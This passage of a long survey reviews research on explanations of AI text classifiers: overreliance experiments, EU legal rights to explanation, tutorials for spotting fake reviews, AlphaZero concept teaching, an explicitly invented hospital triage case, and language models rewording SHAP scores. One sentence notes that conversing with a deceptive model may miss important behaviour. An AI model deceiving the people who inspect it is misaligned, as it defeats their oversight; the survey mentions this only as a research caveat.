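ChatGPT's explanations improved both rates and took the students well above the model's 60%, which is evidence against the view that written explanations only persuade. The expert explanations did not help, just as they had not helped in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where they came from. Probabilities were a poor guide because ChatGPT was often very confident in its wrong answers.

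Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation in words suits a problem posed in words. A student can compare each step of a logical argument with the question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The studies also used different models and explanations, so the difference in results may have other causes. Each LSAT group had 20 students, all with a background in science or technology. No group answered the LSAT questions unaided, so the study shows that students working with the model beat the model alone, but not whether they beat students working alone. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

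Explanations may be riskier in unusual cases. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models stood in for users and judged whether predictions were reliable. Written explanations raised their accuracy from 95.0% to 98.3% on ordinary cases but lowered it from 30.0% to 15.0% on cases unlike the training data. The two models differed greatly on these unusual cases. GPT-4o almost never flagged an unreliable prediction, with or without an explanation, so the result justifies running the same test on people but cannot replace it.

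### Getting people to check

Readers can check a source, a contradiction or a logical argument without knowing anything about the model. Highlighted words are harder to check, because they show which words influenced the model's answer but not whether the answer was right. This may explain much of the difference between the experiments, although no single study has tested it across all these kinds of explanation.

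Similar past cases also give readers something to compare. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment where non-experts used simple classifiers on a table of personal details and on short texts. Similar examples were the only explanations that improved accuracy on either task. On the table task, people who saw highlights did worse than the control group. In the bank, the model might recommend refusing a loan while the loan officer sees that two earlier applicants with similar finances both repaid, which gives her a reason to re-examine the application.

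Designers can also slow people down. According to the review in *Is That Clear?* (2026), encouraging people to deliberate or making it more worthwhile to verify an answer can reduce overreliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen could be effective. Marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced overreliance, but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

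If a warning makes the loan officer catch an extra 20% of the model's errors, team accuracy rises by 0.15 × 20 = 3 percentage points. But if it also makes her reject an extra 3.5% of the correct recommendations, accuracy falls by 0.85 × 3.5, or about 3 points, which cancels the gain. A study that reports only a fall in overreliance therefore doesn't show whether team accuracy improved.

### What people prefer

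People may prefer one explanation and make better decisions with another. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026), 166 people compared two kinds of explanation for six online reviews that might be fake. One highlighted words using relevance propagation. The other was a short text by ChatGPT, which the researchers had prompted to refer to the kinds of clue that ten people had mentioned in interviews, such as a lack of detail or an exaggerated tone.

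Participants rated the two explanations against each other on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to 2 (text much better). The effect size d is the average distance from the neutral midpoint, divided by the standard deviation.

| Quality | Average rating | d |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
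| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

People clearly preferred text, and their comments suggest why. Several found the highlights arbitrary because nothing explained why a word mattered, and one asked for a short note next to each highlight. Others found the text too long, and some wanted a brief text with a few highlights.

The six ratings shouldn't be counted as separate findings, because satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, and people were probably reporting a general impression. The comparison also changed the model along with the format. ChatGPT both labelled the reviews and wrote the text explanations, while the highlights explained a different classifier. A fair test would have to use both text and highlights to explain the same model's reasons.

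The study can't show whether either explanation improves decisions. ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw an explanation of a wrong label, and Naveed and colleagues didn't measure how often participants accepted the labels. "Decision support" meant only that participants felt they had been helped. The study treats persuasiveness as a merit, although a persuasive explanation is a problem when the label is wrong. Faithfulness wasn't tested either. The researchers deliberately asked for explanations that follow people's own reasoning instead of the classifier's, and people may like an explanation partly because it repeats what they already believe.

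In the experiment with Theta, people also rated justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same. Without sources, the average ratings were 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, 70% of workers found the AI useful when it came with adaptive explanations by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their accuracy was no better. The LSAT students did prefer the explanations that helped them most, so preference and performance can agree, but a company that measures only preference can't tell whether they do.

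### What the law gives the person a decision is about

A loan applicant who has been refused needs to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what might change it. The applicant doesn't have to decide whether to rely on the model, because the bank has already made that decision.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision, because the GDPR mentions a right to one only in its non-binding preamble.

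The EU Court of Justice answered much of that question on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

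Because the company must explain what it actually did, its explanation must be faithful. An explanation that only sounds reasonable to the customer, or matches how she thinks credit checks work, would presumably not meet this requirement.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a gap when a loan officer makes the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or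 fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113* of the amended Act, because it is not among the exceptions. In July 2026, however, an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the one that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems. For now, the GDPR is the firmer basis for a claim about a fully automated decision.

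### Why these rights call mainly for local explanations

Both laws give the right to a person affected by a particular decision, so the explanation has to cover that decision. Telling the applicant that income usually matters most would not tell him why the bank refused him. American credit law similarly requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons, usually no more than four, such as card balances that are too high for their credit limits. Such a list is close to a feature attribution that shows only the largest negative scores.

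The Court of Justice's suggestion about different personal data describes a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points and the applicant has 52. Every extra €100 of monthly income adds one point, and closing a credit card adds ten. The bank could truthfully tell him either that he would have got the loan with €800 more a month or that he would have got it without the card. He can probably act on only one of these, and a true explanation may leave that one out.

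If a language model read the application and gave its own reason for the refusal, the bank would have to test that reason, for instance by changing the stated income and running the model again.

Some of the information these laws require is more general. The applicant may need to know what kinds of data the bank uses, how it combines them and what the loan officer did with the recommendation. But a full global explanation would be hard to read and could reveal the bank's trade secrets. A local explanation also can't show him whether the bank treats people from his neighbourhood worse than others with the same finances. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions, which an applicant usually can't do but a regulator can demand.

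## People as learners from a model

Unlike an end user, who can go back to the model for every new decision, a learner wants to manage without it. A hotel manager who uses a classifier to find fake reviews might hope to learn to recognise them herself. For that to work, the model must have found something she doesn't already know, and its explanations must present it in a form she can remember.

### What a model can teach

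Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, distinguish two ways of using a model. In the emulating mode, the model learns to reproduce people's judgement from labels they supply, as in object recognition and most sentiment classification. When its output differs from people's judgement, the model is usually wrong. Its explanations can help someone debug it, but people can learn little about the task from them.

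In the discovering mode, the labels record what happened, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail or whether a reviewer really stayed at the hotel. People often judge such things badly, but the labels don't depend on their judgement, so a model can find patterns that people have missed. Lai and colleagues describe the two modes as ends of a continuum, because a novice may still learn much from a model that emulates experts.

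Their example of a discovered pattern is that the word "Chicago" is strongly associated with fake reviews of Chicago hotels. People who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Few readers would guess this from seeing the word highlighted.

A pattern may also hold only in the model's training data. Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" might be part of a specific comparison in a review of a New York hotel. Learners are poorly equipped to notice this because people who already know which signs to trust have less need of the model.

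For a strict test of learning, researchers have to take the help away:

learning = unaided accuracy after the lesson − unaided accuracy without the lesson

The test should also use new examples, so that people can't answer from memory. Someone who scores 55% alone, 75% with highlights and 55% after the highlights are removed has had useful help but has learned nothing. Arora and colleagues' hotel-review study also removed the explanations before the test, but it measured what people had learned about the classifier, not how well they could spot fakes.

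### Short lessons in spotting fake reviews

Lai and colleagues used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowd workers who imagined a stay. Most of their lessons came from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a shallow model that adds up a weight for each word. It labelled 86.3% of the test reviews correctly.

They compared two kinds of lesson, which they call model-driven tutorials. One was a list of six guidelines taken from earlier papers on fake reviews, for instance that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones contain more detail about the room's layout. The other was a series of ten training reviews. For each review, people guessed the label, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the ten most important words, coloured green for genuine or red for fake.

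The researchers chose the ten reviews at random, by submodular pick (which looks for examples that cover many important words), or by a new method based on spaced repetition. The new method counts a word as covered only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart.

In the first experiment, 480 crowd workers each judged 20 new reviews without help. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis, gives the exact results:

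| Tutorial | Unaided accuracy | Found it useful | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | 10.0 minutes |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% | 14.5 minutes |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% | 17.9 minutes |
| Examples from submodular pick | 57.8% | 72.5% | 18.1 minutes |
| Examples with spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% | 19.4 minutes |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 59.2% | 90.0% | 18.6 minutes |

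This is learning in the strict sense, but the gains were small. The largest, 6.3 percentage points, is about one more correct answer in 20 and closes only a fifth of the gap between untrained people and the model. Only the guidelines and the random examples gave a statistically significant improvement over no tutorial. No tutorial was significantly better than another, although the researchers had predicted that carefully chosen examples would beat random ones.

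People's opinions were a poor guide to how much they had learned. They were most accurate with the random examples but rated them the least useful, while 90% liked the combined tutorial, which was no more effective than the others.

Interviews with 16 engineering graduate students suggest why the gains were small. All eight who saw the guidelines remembered and used a couple of them, but those asked about improvements said there were too many to memorise. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven mostly memorised words or matched patterns. One of them concluded that "I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted those words, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember.

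### Help that stays on the screen

The second experiment gave another 480 people the combined tutorial and then varied the help they had during the test.

| Help during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Important words in one colour | 57.8% |
| Important words in red or green | 70.7% |
| Red and green words, and the predicted label | 72.3% |
| The same, with the guidelines available | 70.5% |
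| The same, with a statement that the model is about 86% accurate | 74.0% |

The group without help scored about the same as the group with the same tutorial in the first experiment, so that result seems stable. Highlights raised accuracy by about ten points, but only if their colour showed which label each word supported. Adding the predicted label or anything else made no significant difference.

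The red and green words, which Lai and colleagues call signed highlights, reveal much of the model's answer. A linear model decides by adding up the weights behind the colours, so it will probably label a review fake if it has more red than green. Someone can therefore score well by comparing the amounts of colour, without learning anything about reviews. Even so, people scored lower than the 86% or so they would have reached by accepting every predicted label.

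Of the 320 people who had signed highlights, 26 scored higher than the model on their own set of 20 reviews, compared with 2 of the 480 in the first experiment. The difference is real, but some of the 26 probably beat the model by luck, since each set had only 20 reviews.

### A linear model against BERT

The third experiment compared the SVM with BERT, a deep model that labelled 90.9% of the test reviews correctly. BERT's highlights came from either LIME or its attention weights. Attention weights are never negative, so those highlights could have only one colour. Half of the 480 people had a tutorial with ten spaced-repetition examples. Everyone then saw highlights but no predicted labels during the test.

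| Source of the highlights | Model's accuracy | People without a tutorial | People after a tutorial | Found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 86.3% | 64.1% | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| BERT, using LIME | 90.9% | 59.2% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
| BERT, using attention | 90.9% | 54.1% | 58.2% | 47.5% |

The SVM was less accurate than BERT but helped people more. People who saw the SVM's highlights without a tutorial did about as well as people who had both a tutorial and highlights from BERT with LIME. The differences between the three sources of highlights were all statistically significant, as was the overall effect of the tutorials.

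Attention did worst, but its highlights used only one colour, and the second experiment had already shown that one-colour highlights don't help even when they come from a linear model. Comparing the SVM with BERT and LIME is fairer because both used red and green. However, this comparison changes both the model and the accuracy of the explanation, since the SVM's weights are exact and LIME only approximates BERT. The experiment had no group that saw LIME's highlights for the SVM, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the approximation.

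The SVM's advantage is nevertheless plausible. The SVM gives "Chicago" the same weight in every review, so people can learn a rule from ten examples that also applies to new reviews. With BERT, they may see the word in red in one review and in green in the next. Lai and colleagues had predicted the result partly because earlier work found that an SVM's important words vary less from review to review.

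Everyone in this experiment had the highlights for every review they judged, including during the test, so the 72.8% doesn't measure learning in the strict sense. The tutorials added 8.7, 5.7 and 4.1 points to people's scores with the same highlights, which suggests that they had learned to use them better.

### The AXPLR experiment

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran a similar experiment with AXPLR, their method for recomputing the weights of overlapping patterns. They recruited 100 crowd workers and gave 25 of them each type of explanation: highlights from an SVM, the flat list of pattern weights, a simple version of AXPLR, or a version whose entries people could unfold. Everyone went through the same steps:

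1. Judge ten hotel reviews without help.
2. Study ten other reviews, chosen by submodular pick, with the right answers, the model's predictions and its explanations.
3. Judge the original ten reviews again, still without help but with their earlier answers on display.
4. Judge the same ten once more, now with the model's explanations but not its predictions.

| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After it, without help | After it, with explanations | Model |
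|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM highlights | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Flat list of patterns | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, simple | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, unfoldable | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The figures are average scores out of ten. The tutorial alone produced no significant gain in any group. With explanations on the screen, every group did significantly better than before, but no type of explanation was significantly better than another.

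Some people learned more than single words. Among those who scored at least eight with explanations, people who had studied patterns mentioned features such as pronouns close together. Those who had studied the SVM mostly mentioned words, and one just checked whether a review had "more red than green". The researchers chose these answers by hand from the best performers, so the answers show what a person can learn from the patterns but not how often people do.

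### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that on-screen explanations help, but that people still perform far worse than the model. Their results seem to conflict on whether a tutorial works on its own. Lai and colleagues measured gains of 3.2 to 6.3 points, while the average unaided score in the AXPLR experiment went from 5.49 to 5.46 out of ten.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni chose their examples by submodular pick, which had the smallest gain in the larger study, and not a significant one. A group of 25 was also too small to reliably detect an improvement of half a review in ten. Seeing their earlier answers may also have encouraged participants to repeat them. Together, the studies suggest that a short tutorial has at most a small effect and that examples chosen by submodular pick may have none.

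The two studies also disagree about whether learners need reasons. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that AXPLR's greater plausibility didn't help because people can apply a useful pattern without knowing why it works. Lai and colleagues want tutorials to explain why a word matters, or to have learners propose theories and check them against the model. Neither study compared tutorials with and without reasons.

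One participant's answer supports both views. The participant scored eight out of ten and thought that fake reviews repeat "Chicago" so that search engines will find them. The rule worked on these reviews, but the reason was wrong, because the fake reviews were written by people who had imagined a stay. The right reason would be more useful for other reviews, because it suggests that fake reviews of a New York hotel would overuse "New York" and that a fake by someone who knows the hotel well might not overuse the city's name at all.

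### What the experiments show about depth

The AXPLR experiment can't show whether shallow models teach better than deep ones, because all its models were shallow. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni included the SVM because Lai and colleagues had found that it worked better than BERT, so their choice is not independent evidence for that finding.

The two studies do agree that people don't necessarily learn more from a more accurate model. In one study, BERT beat the SVM by 4.6 points, but people did worse with its explanations. In the other, the SVM scored 9.40 and the pattern classifier 8.20, but people did equally well with both. Designers choosing a model to help people with a task like this should therefore test the more accurate model's explanations on people before giving up a simple model for a few points of accuracy.

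We don't yet know whether a model's depth affects what people can do after learning from it. The only experiment with a deep model left the highlights on, and the experiments that removed them used shallow models. To find out, an experiment would have to give one group a tutorial from the SVM and another a tutorial from BERT, then test both without highlights. The test should include reviews from another city, since both studies drew their training and test reviews from the same collection.

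### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People have learned from a deep model in chess. The program AlphaZero taught itself the game by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players don't use.

They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that the program chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then searched for a list of numbers v, representing a concept, that satisfied this condition at every move:

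v · (activations in the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations in the worse line)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The search also pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, so the concept depends on as few activations as possible. For some concepts the inequality is reversed, because a good plan can also be to prevent something.

To find which of the resulting concepts were useful for teaching, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They picked a version that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They discarded 97.6% of the concepts this way, and 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could describe them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

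Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the solutions consisted only of moves.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
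| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated to the same square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage, contrary to what players normally learn about the value of the pieces.

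The test meets the strict definition of learning, because the grandmasters had no help with the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, given the small number of players, and acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped to rule this out. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only with the student program, which learned much less from random positions.

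This success doesn't contradict the hotel-review results. The grandmasters could work out the purpose of a plan from a series of moves, but the crowd workers could make little sense of the word "Chicago" shown in red. The chess researchers also kept only the few concepts that another learner had already managed to use. Nobody has tried that kind of selection on the hotel reviews, where the tutorials covered the words the classifier weighted most.

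### Models that teach in conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should, like good teachers, find out what a user already knows. The model would keep track of what the user understands over a long conversation and take the initiative in explaining, and the user would in turn get a better idea of how the model works. For example, a chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and set puzzles just beyond that player's current ability instead of giving every player the same set.

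They suggest a form of simulatability test. For instance, if someone learns from a conversation that a model prefers flowery answers, researchers can check whether that person correctly predicts the model's ratings of new answers. If researchers can't get the right answer from the model, they can measure the practical result, such as whether a player's chess rating rises.

Someone who can predict a model's ratings knows the model but does not necessarily know the task. A person could learn to predict a fake-review classifier perfectly, including its mistakes, and be no better at spotting fakes than the classifier. A hotel manager who wants to learn to spot fakes therefore needs to be tested against the true labels. Kim and colleagues say that models have little understanding of why they behave as they do, but whether a model describes its reasoning faithfully matters less to her, because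 she can check any rule it suggests against reviews whose origin she knows.

When a model teaches through conversation, learners who ask different questions get different lessons. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that this makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues accept this and suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, with people for the final test. Poché and colleagues' work on simulated readers gives a reason for caution, since a model that can already do the task may pass the test without learning from the lesson.

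The proposal also depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say that conversation with a deceptive model may miss important behaviour, so for high-stakes safety work they prefer methods that inspect the model's internals. They report no trial with users, and their examples of models teaching people are hypothetical.

### Skill after talking to a language model

A conversation with an AI can improve someone's answers without improving their skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a study over several weeks in which people judged news items alone and discussed others with an AI. Their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on average during the assisted sessions. But by the fourth week, their accuracy at judging new items alone straight after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points.

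The study also found no significant change in how well people did alone before they used the AI. Together, the two results suggest that people gained no lasting skill, but they don't show a permanent loss of skill. The drop came mainly from people failing to recognise fake items. The researchers think that people who had learned to trust the AI's checks may have become less watchful.

These conversations aimed to correct particular false beliefs, so they are a weak test of how well a language model could teach. In Lai and colleagues' tutorials, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's, and the lesson ended before the test began. A developer could build both features into a conversation and then measure unaided accuracy some weeks later. If the misinformation study had measured accuracy only while the AI was available, it would have seemed to show that people had learned.

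## Choosing scope, model and role for one system

A single system often has to serve evaluators, debuggers, end users and learners at once. Surveys of readers and builders give some idea of what each group wants, but the builder still has to decide who gets which explanation.

### What different readers use and want

Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify roughly 2,000 papers out of 14,676 search results, and these papers also show which scope researchers choose in different fields. One of the two checked 100 papers by hand and found more than 90% of the labels correct.

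Local explanations accounted for 66.5% of the papers in healthcare, 57.7% in the social sciences, economics and education, and 25.0% in neuroscience. Calderon and Reichart think this is because patients and therapists care about individual decisions, while neuroscientists study how the mind works in general. The neuroscience figure also reflects their classification, since 64% of the neuroscience papers used probes, which they class as global. These percentages don't measure whether the explanations researchers chose helped their readers.

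Convenience also seems to affect which explanations researchers use, since prompting a model to explain itself takes little technical skill. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 in fields outside language processing, 48.7% of those using large language models relied on explanations the models wrote themselves, compared with 6.2% of the other papers. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption concerning because researchers still disagree about how reliable such explanations are.

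In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build or study explainable language systems, ten from companies and five from universities. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, but 11 of the 15 said their methods did not meet their goals. Above all, they wanted explanations to be faithful and easy to understand.

The interviewees' complaints were mostly practical. Clients might not understand an explanation that made sense to a developer. Some methods were too slow for live use or needed too much memory for large models. A developer explaining a medical text classifier might not know enough medicine to judge the explanation. Several interviewees wanted explanations tailored to each group of readers. No patients, doctors or other end users took part, so the interviews show only what builders think their readers need.

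### Global and local explanations side by side

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) made a rare direct comparison of global and local explanations in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*. They showed 42 online participants both kinds of explanation for the same classifier, a linear model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 86.3% accuracy. Participants first labelled eight reviews themselves, some with an explanation and some without. They then rated four explanations of another review, and for a final review chose the explanation they trusted most.

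| Explanation | Scope | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights from a surrogate logistic regression | Global | 3.04 | 27 of 39 |
| Rules from a surrogate decision tree | Global | 2.96 | 9 of 39 |
| Anchor, a rule that covers similar reviews | Group of outputs | 2.62 | 1 of 39 |
| LIME | Local | 2.55 | 2 of 39 |

People clearly preferred the global explanations, but the narrower ones helped them work faster. Anchor reduced response times the most, and rules generally helped more than lists of words. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that global explanations are more satisfying and trustworthy but less practical, by which they mean only slower to use. The study therefore can't show whether any of the explanations helped people label reviews correctly.

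The preference for global explanations may also depend on the model. The logistic regression reproduced 99% of the classifier's labels because both models were linear, while the 20-rule decision tree reproduced 76%. A deep model would be much harder to summarise as faithfully in a list of words. People also justified their trust by plausibility, saying for example that the words were "really related to the movie".

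### An invented case: sorting patients' complaints

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital receives 1,000 written complaints a month, and about 100 of them concern a patient who is still at risk. Nurses can read 200 of them on the day they arrive. The rest can wait up to two weeks, so the hospital wants a program that puts the most urgent ones first. The hospital has several years of complaints, with a record of whether an investigation later found that the patient had been at risk.

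The simplest option is a pattern-based linear model. It starts from a constant of −1.0, adds 1.5 for "chest pain" and 0.8 for "nobody called back", and subtracts 1.2 for "car park". "Dad has chest pain again and nobody called back" scores 1.3, a 79% probability of being urgent. But "My chest pain has gone, but nobody called back about the car park fine" scores 0.1, or 52%, and "Mum can't keep her heart tablets down" matches no pattern and gets 27%. Both results are wrong, and anyone who can see the weights can work out why.

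Another option is a fine-tuned transformer, a pretrained language model that the hospital trains further on its past complaints. It may learn that a patient who can't keep tablets down is at risk, even if no past complaint used those words. The hospital would need post-hoc methods to explain the scores, but it could run the model on its own computers, examine the internal features and retrain it.

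The hospital could also give a large language model a written definition of urgency and ask it to score each complaint. This approach needs past complaints only for testing, and staff can change the definition in an afternoon. The model can write a reason for every score, although that reason may not be what produced the score. If the hospital uses a commercial model over the internet, it can't inspect the activations, and it has to repeat its tests whenever the company changes the model.

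The hospital tests all three models on 1,000 past complaints not used in training. It counts how many of the 100 urgent complaints each model ranks among the 200 most urgent. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a program that called every complaint non-urgent would be right 90% of the time. The pattern model finds 81 of the urgent complaints, the transformer 92 and the large language model 93.

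The hospital chooses the transformer. It finds 11 more patients at risk than the pattern model does, and the large language model finds only one more than the transformer, which could easily be chance. If the pattern model had found 91 patients, it would have been the better choice because everyone could read its weights. A hospital with few past complaints to train on would probably start with the large language model.

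### One explanation for each role

| Reader | Scope and form | What is gained | What is lost | What to measure before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: the head of patient safety | Global: error rates for different groups of patients, and how often changing one detail changes the result | She can find faults that no single complaint would reveal | The causes of the faults, and probably some rare faults | How well she predicts the results for new complaints, especially those the transformer gets wrong |
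| Debugger: a developer working with a nurse | Global: the internal features with the largest effects, with example texts for each | One repair applies to every complaint | Days of skilled work, and some features may have the wrong label | Urgent complaints found before and after each repair, at this hospital and another |
| End user: a nurse reading the day's complaints | Local: the score, with the sentence that raised it most marked in the complaint | She can check the sentence in seconds | Anything that lowered the score, and perhaps her attention to the other sentences | How many right and wrong results she accepts and how long she takes, compared with seeing the score alone |
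| Learner: a new member of staff | Global: about six patterns from the linear model, with past complaints and their real outcomes | The patterns are easy to remember and work without the system | The context that the transformer uses | Accuracy on new complaints without help, some weeks later |

The nurse's explanation needs to be compared with the confidence score alone, because in Bansal and colleagues' experiments highlights gave no benefit beyond that of a confidence score. Finding the sentence to highlight by deletion takes 13 runs of the transformer for a 12-sentence complaint, one on the full text and one with each sentence removed.

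More elaborate methods could cause delays. In Cesarini and colleagues' tests, LIME took about one second to explain a review. SHAP took 40 seconds with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and it needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory when the vocabulary grew to 10,000 words. At 40 seconds each, explaining 200 complaints would take more than two hours.

The learner's patterns come from the linear model, which the hospital had already built for comparison. They don't explain the transformer, but they are enough for a trainee, who only needs to recognise urgent complaints.

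The table would change with a different model. The evaluator and the debugger could both use the pattern model's list of weights, though they would still have to test for overlapping patterns. With a commercial language model, the debugger could rewrite the instructions or add examples but not switch off a feature. The hospital could show the nurse a sentence that the model quoted as its reason, but only after testing whether removing such sentences lowers the score.

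### Two conflicts between readers

Suppose the transformer has learned to lower the score when people apologise, as in "Sorry to trouble you", because such complaints were seldom urgent in the past. Each apology has a small effect, but a few urgent complaints drop out of the top 200. The nurse can't notice this because she sees only the selected complaints, and the marked sentence is the one that raised the score.

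To find the fault, the debugger needs to see which features lower scores and which complaints the transformer did not select. Giving the nurse the same detail would defeat the purpose of the system, because if each explanation took ten minutes to read, 200 complaints would take 33 hours, compared with 33 minutes at ten seconds each. The hospital therefore needs two separate explanations. It should also have someone read a random sample of the other 800 complaints soon after they arrive, since explanations of the selected complaints can't show what the system missed.

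The debugger's needs can also conflict with the learner's. Suppose the hospital used to investigate complaints more thoroughly if they mentioned a lawyer, and so found more at-risk patients through those complaints. Both the transformer and the pattern model now treat "lawyer" as a sign of urgency. A faithful list of patterns has to include the word, or the debugger won't know to remove it. But a trainee who learned that list would put people who threaten to sue ahead of people who are more seriously ill.

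Leaving "lawyer" out makes the list better for teaching but unfaithful to the model. Repairing the model resolves this conflict, but the same problem will arise with every misleading pattern that nobody has found yet. So someone who knows the subject has to choose what to teach, and the trainee should know that the list is a selection.

### Rewording one explanation for several readers

Some of these readers do need the same information in different words. The nurse and the patient who complained might both want to know why a complaint had to wait. Several recent systems therefore calculate one explanation and have a language model reword it for each reader.

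A written version of SHAP scores can be much easier to use than the scores themselves. In a medical test for *NEURON* (2026), SHAP scores accounted for all of a model's output but received only 0.558 out of 1 on criteria meant to reflect human needs. A written version received 0.807 and covered features that made up 94% of the total SHAP value. Most systems that write such explanations do so for predictions from tables of data. *EvalxNLP* (2025) applies the idea to text. In one example, a language model describes the SHAP scores for a misclassified film review, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie".

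Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, describe a system that adjusts the wording to each reader. It represents a reader's preferences as four numbers from 0 to 1, for technical language, length, depth of analysis and practical advice. The numbers start from a typical profile, such as a patient or a clinician, and change when the reader comments on an explanation. Before the reader sees a text, the system checks three things:

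1. The numbers in the text match the original explanation.
2. The text mentions every feature that would have to change for a different result.
3. The style is close to the reader's preferences, according to a language model.

If a text fails a check, the system rewrites it, up to ten times. Vineis and colleagues tested the system on predictions of diabetes and loan default, using two language models. The checks raised the share of complete texts from between 80% and 95% to between 97% and 99%. The share with the right style rose from 39% to 94% in the worst case. Successful texts needed fewer than two rounds on average.

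The correctness score also rose to 100%, from between 96% and 99%, but the score covers only the numbers that the program can compare. A text could give the right number and still describe a reason in a patient's favour as a reason against. Vineis and colleagues also assume that the original explanation is reliable. In their survey, 17 people played patients, clinicians, loan applicants or bank officers and rated the texts' style and quality. The researchers considered correctness guaranteed, so they didn't ask participants to look for errors.

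### How rewording can reverse a reason

Language models can misstate whether a feature counted for or against a decision. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three largest SHAP values behind each of 400 unfavourable decisions, such as refused loans and promotions. All five reported at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset. But their accuracy in describing the direction of a feature's influence ranged from 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

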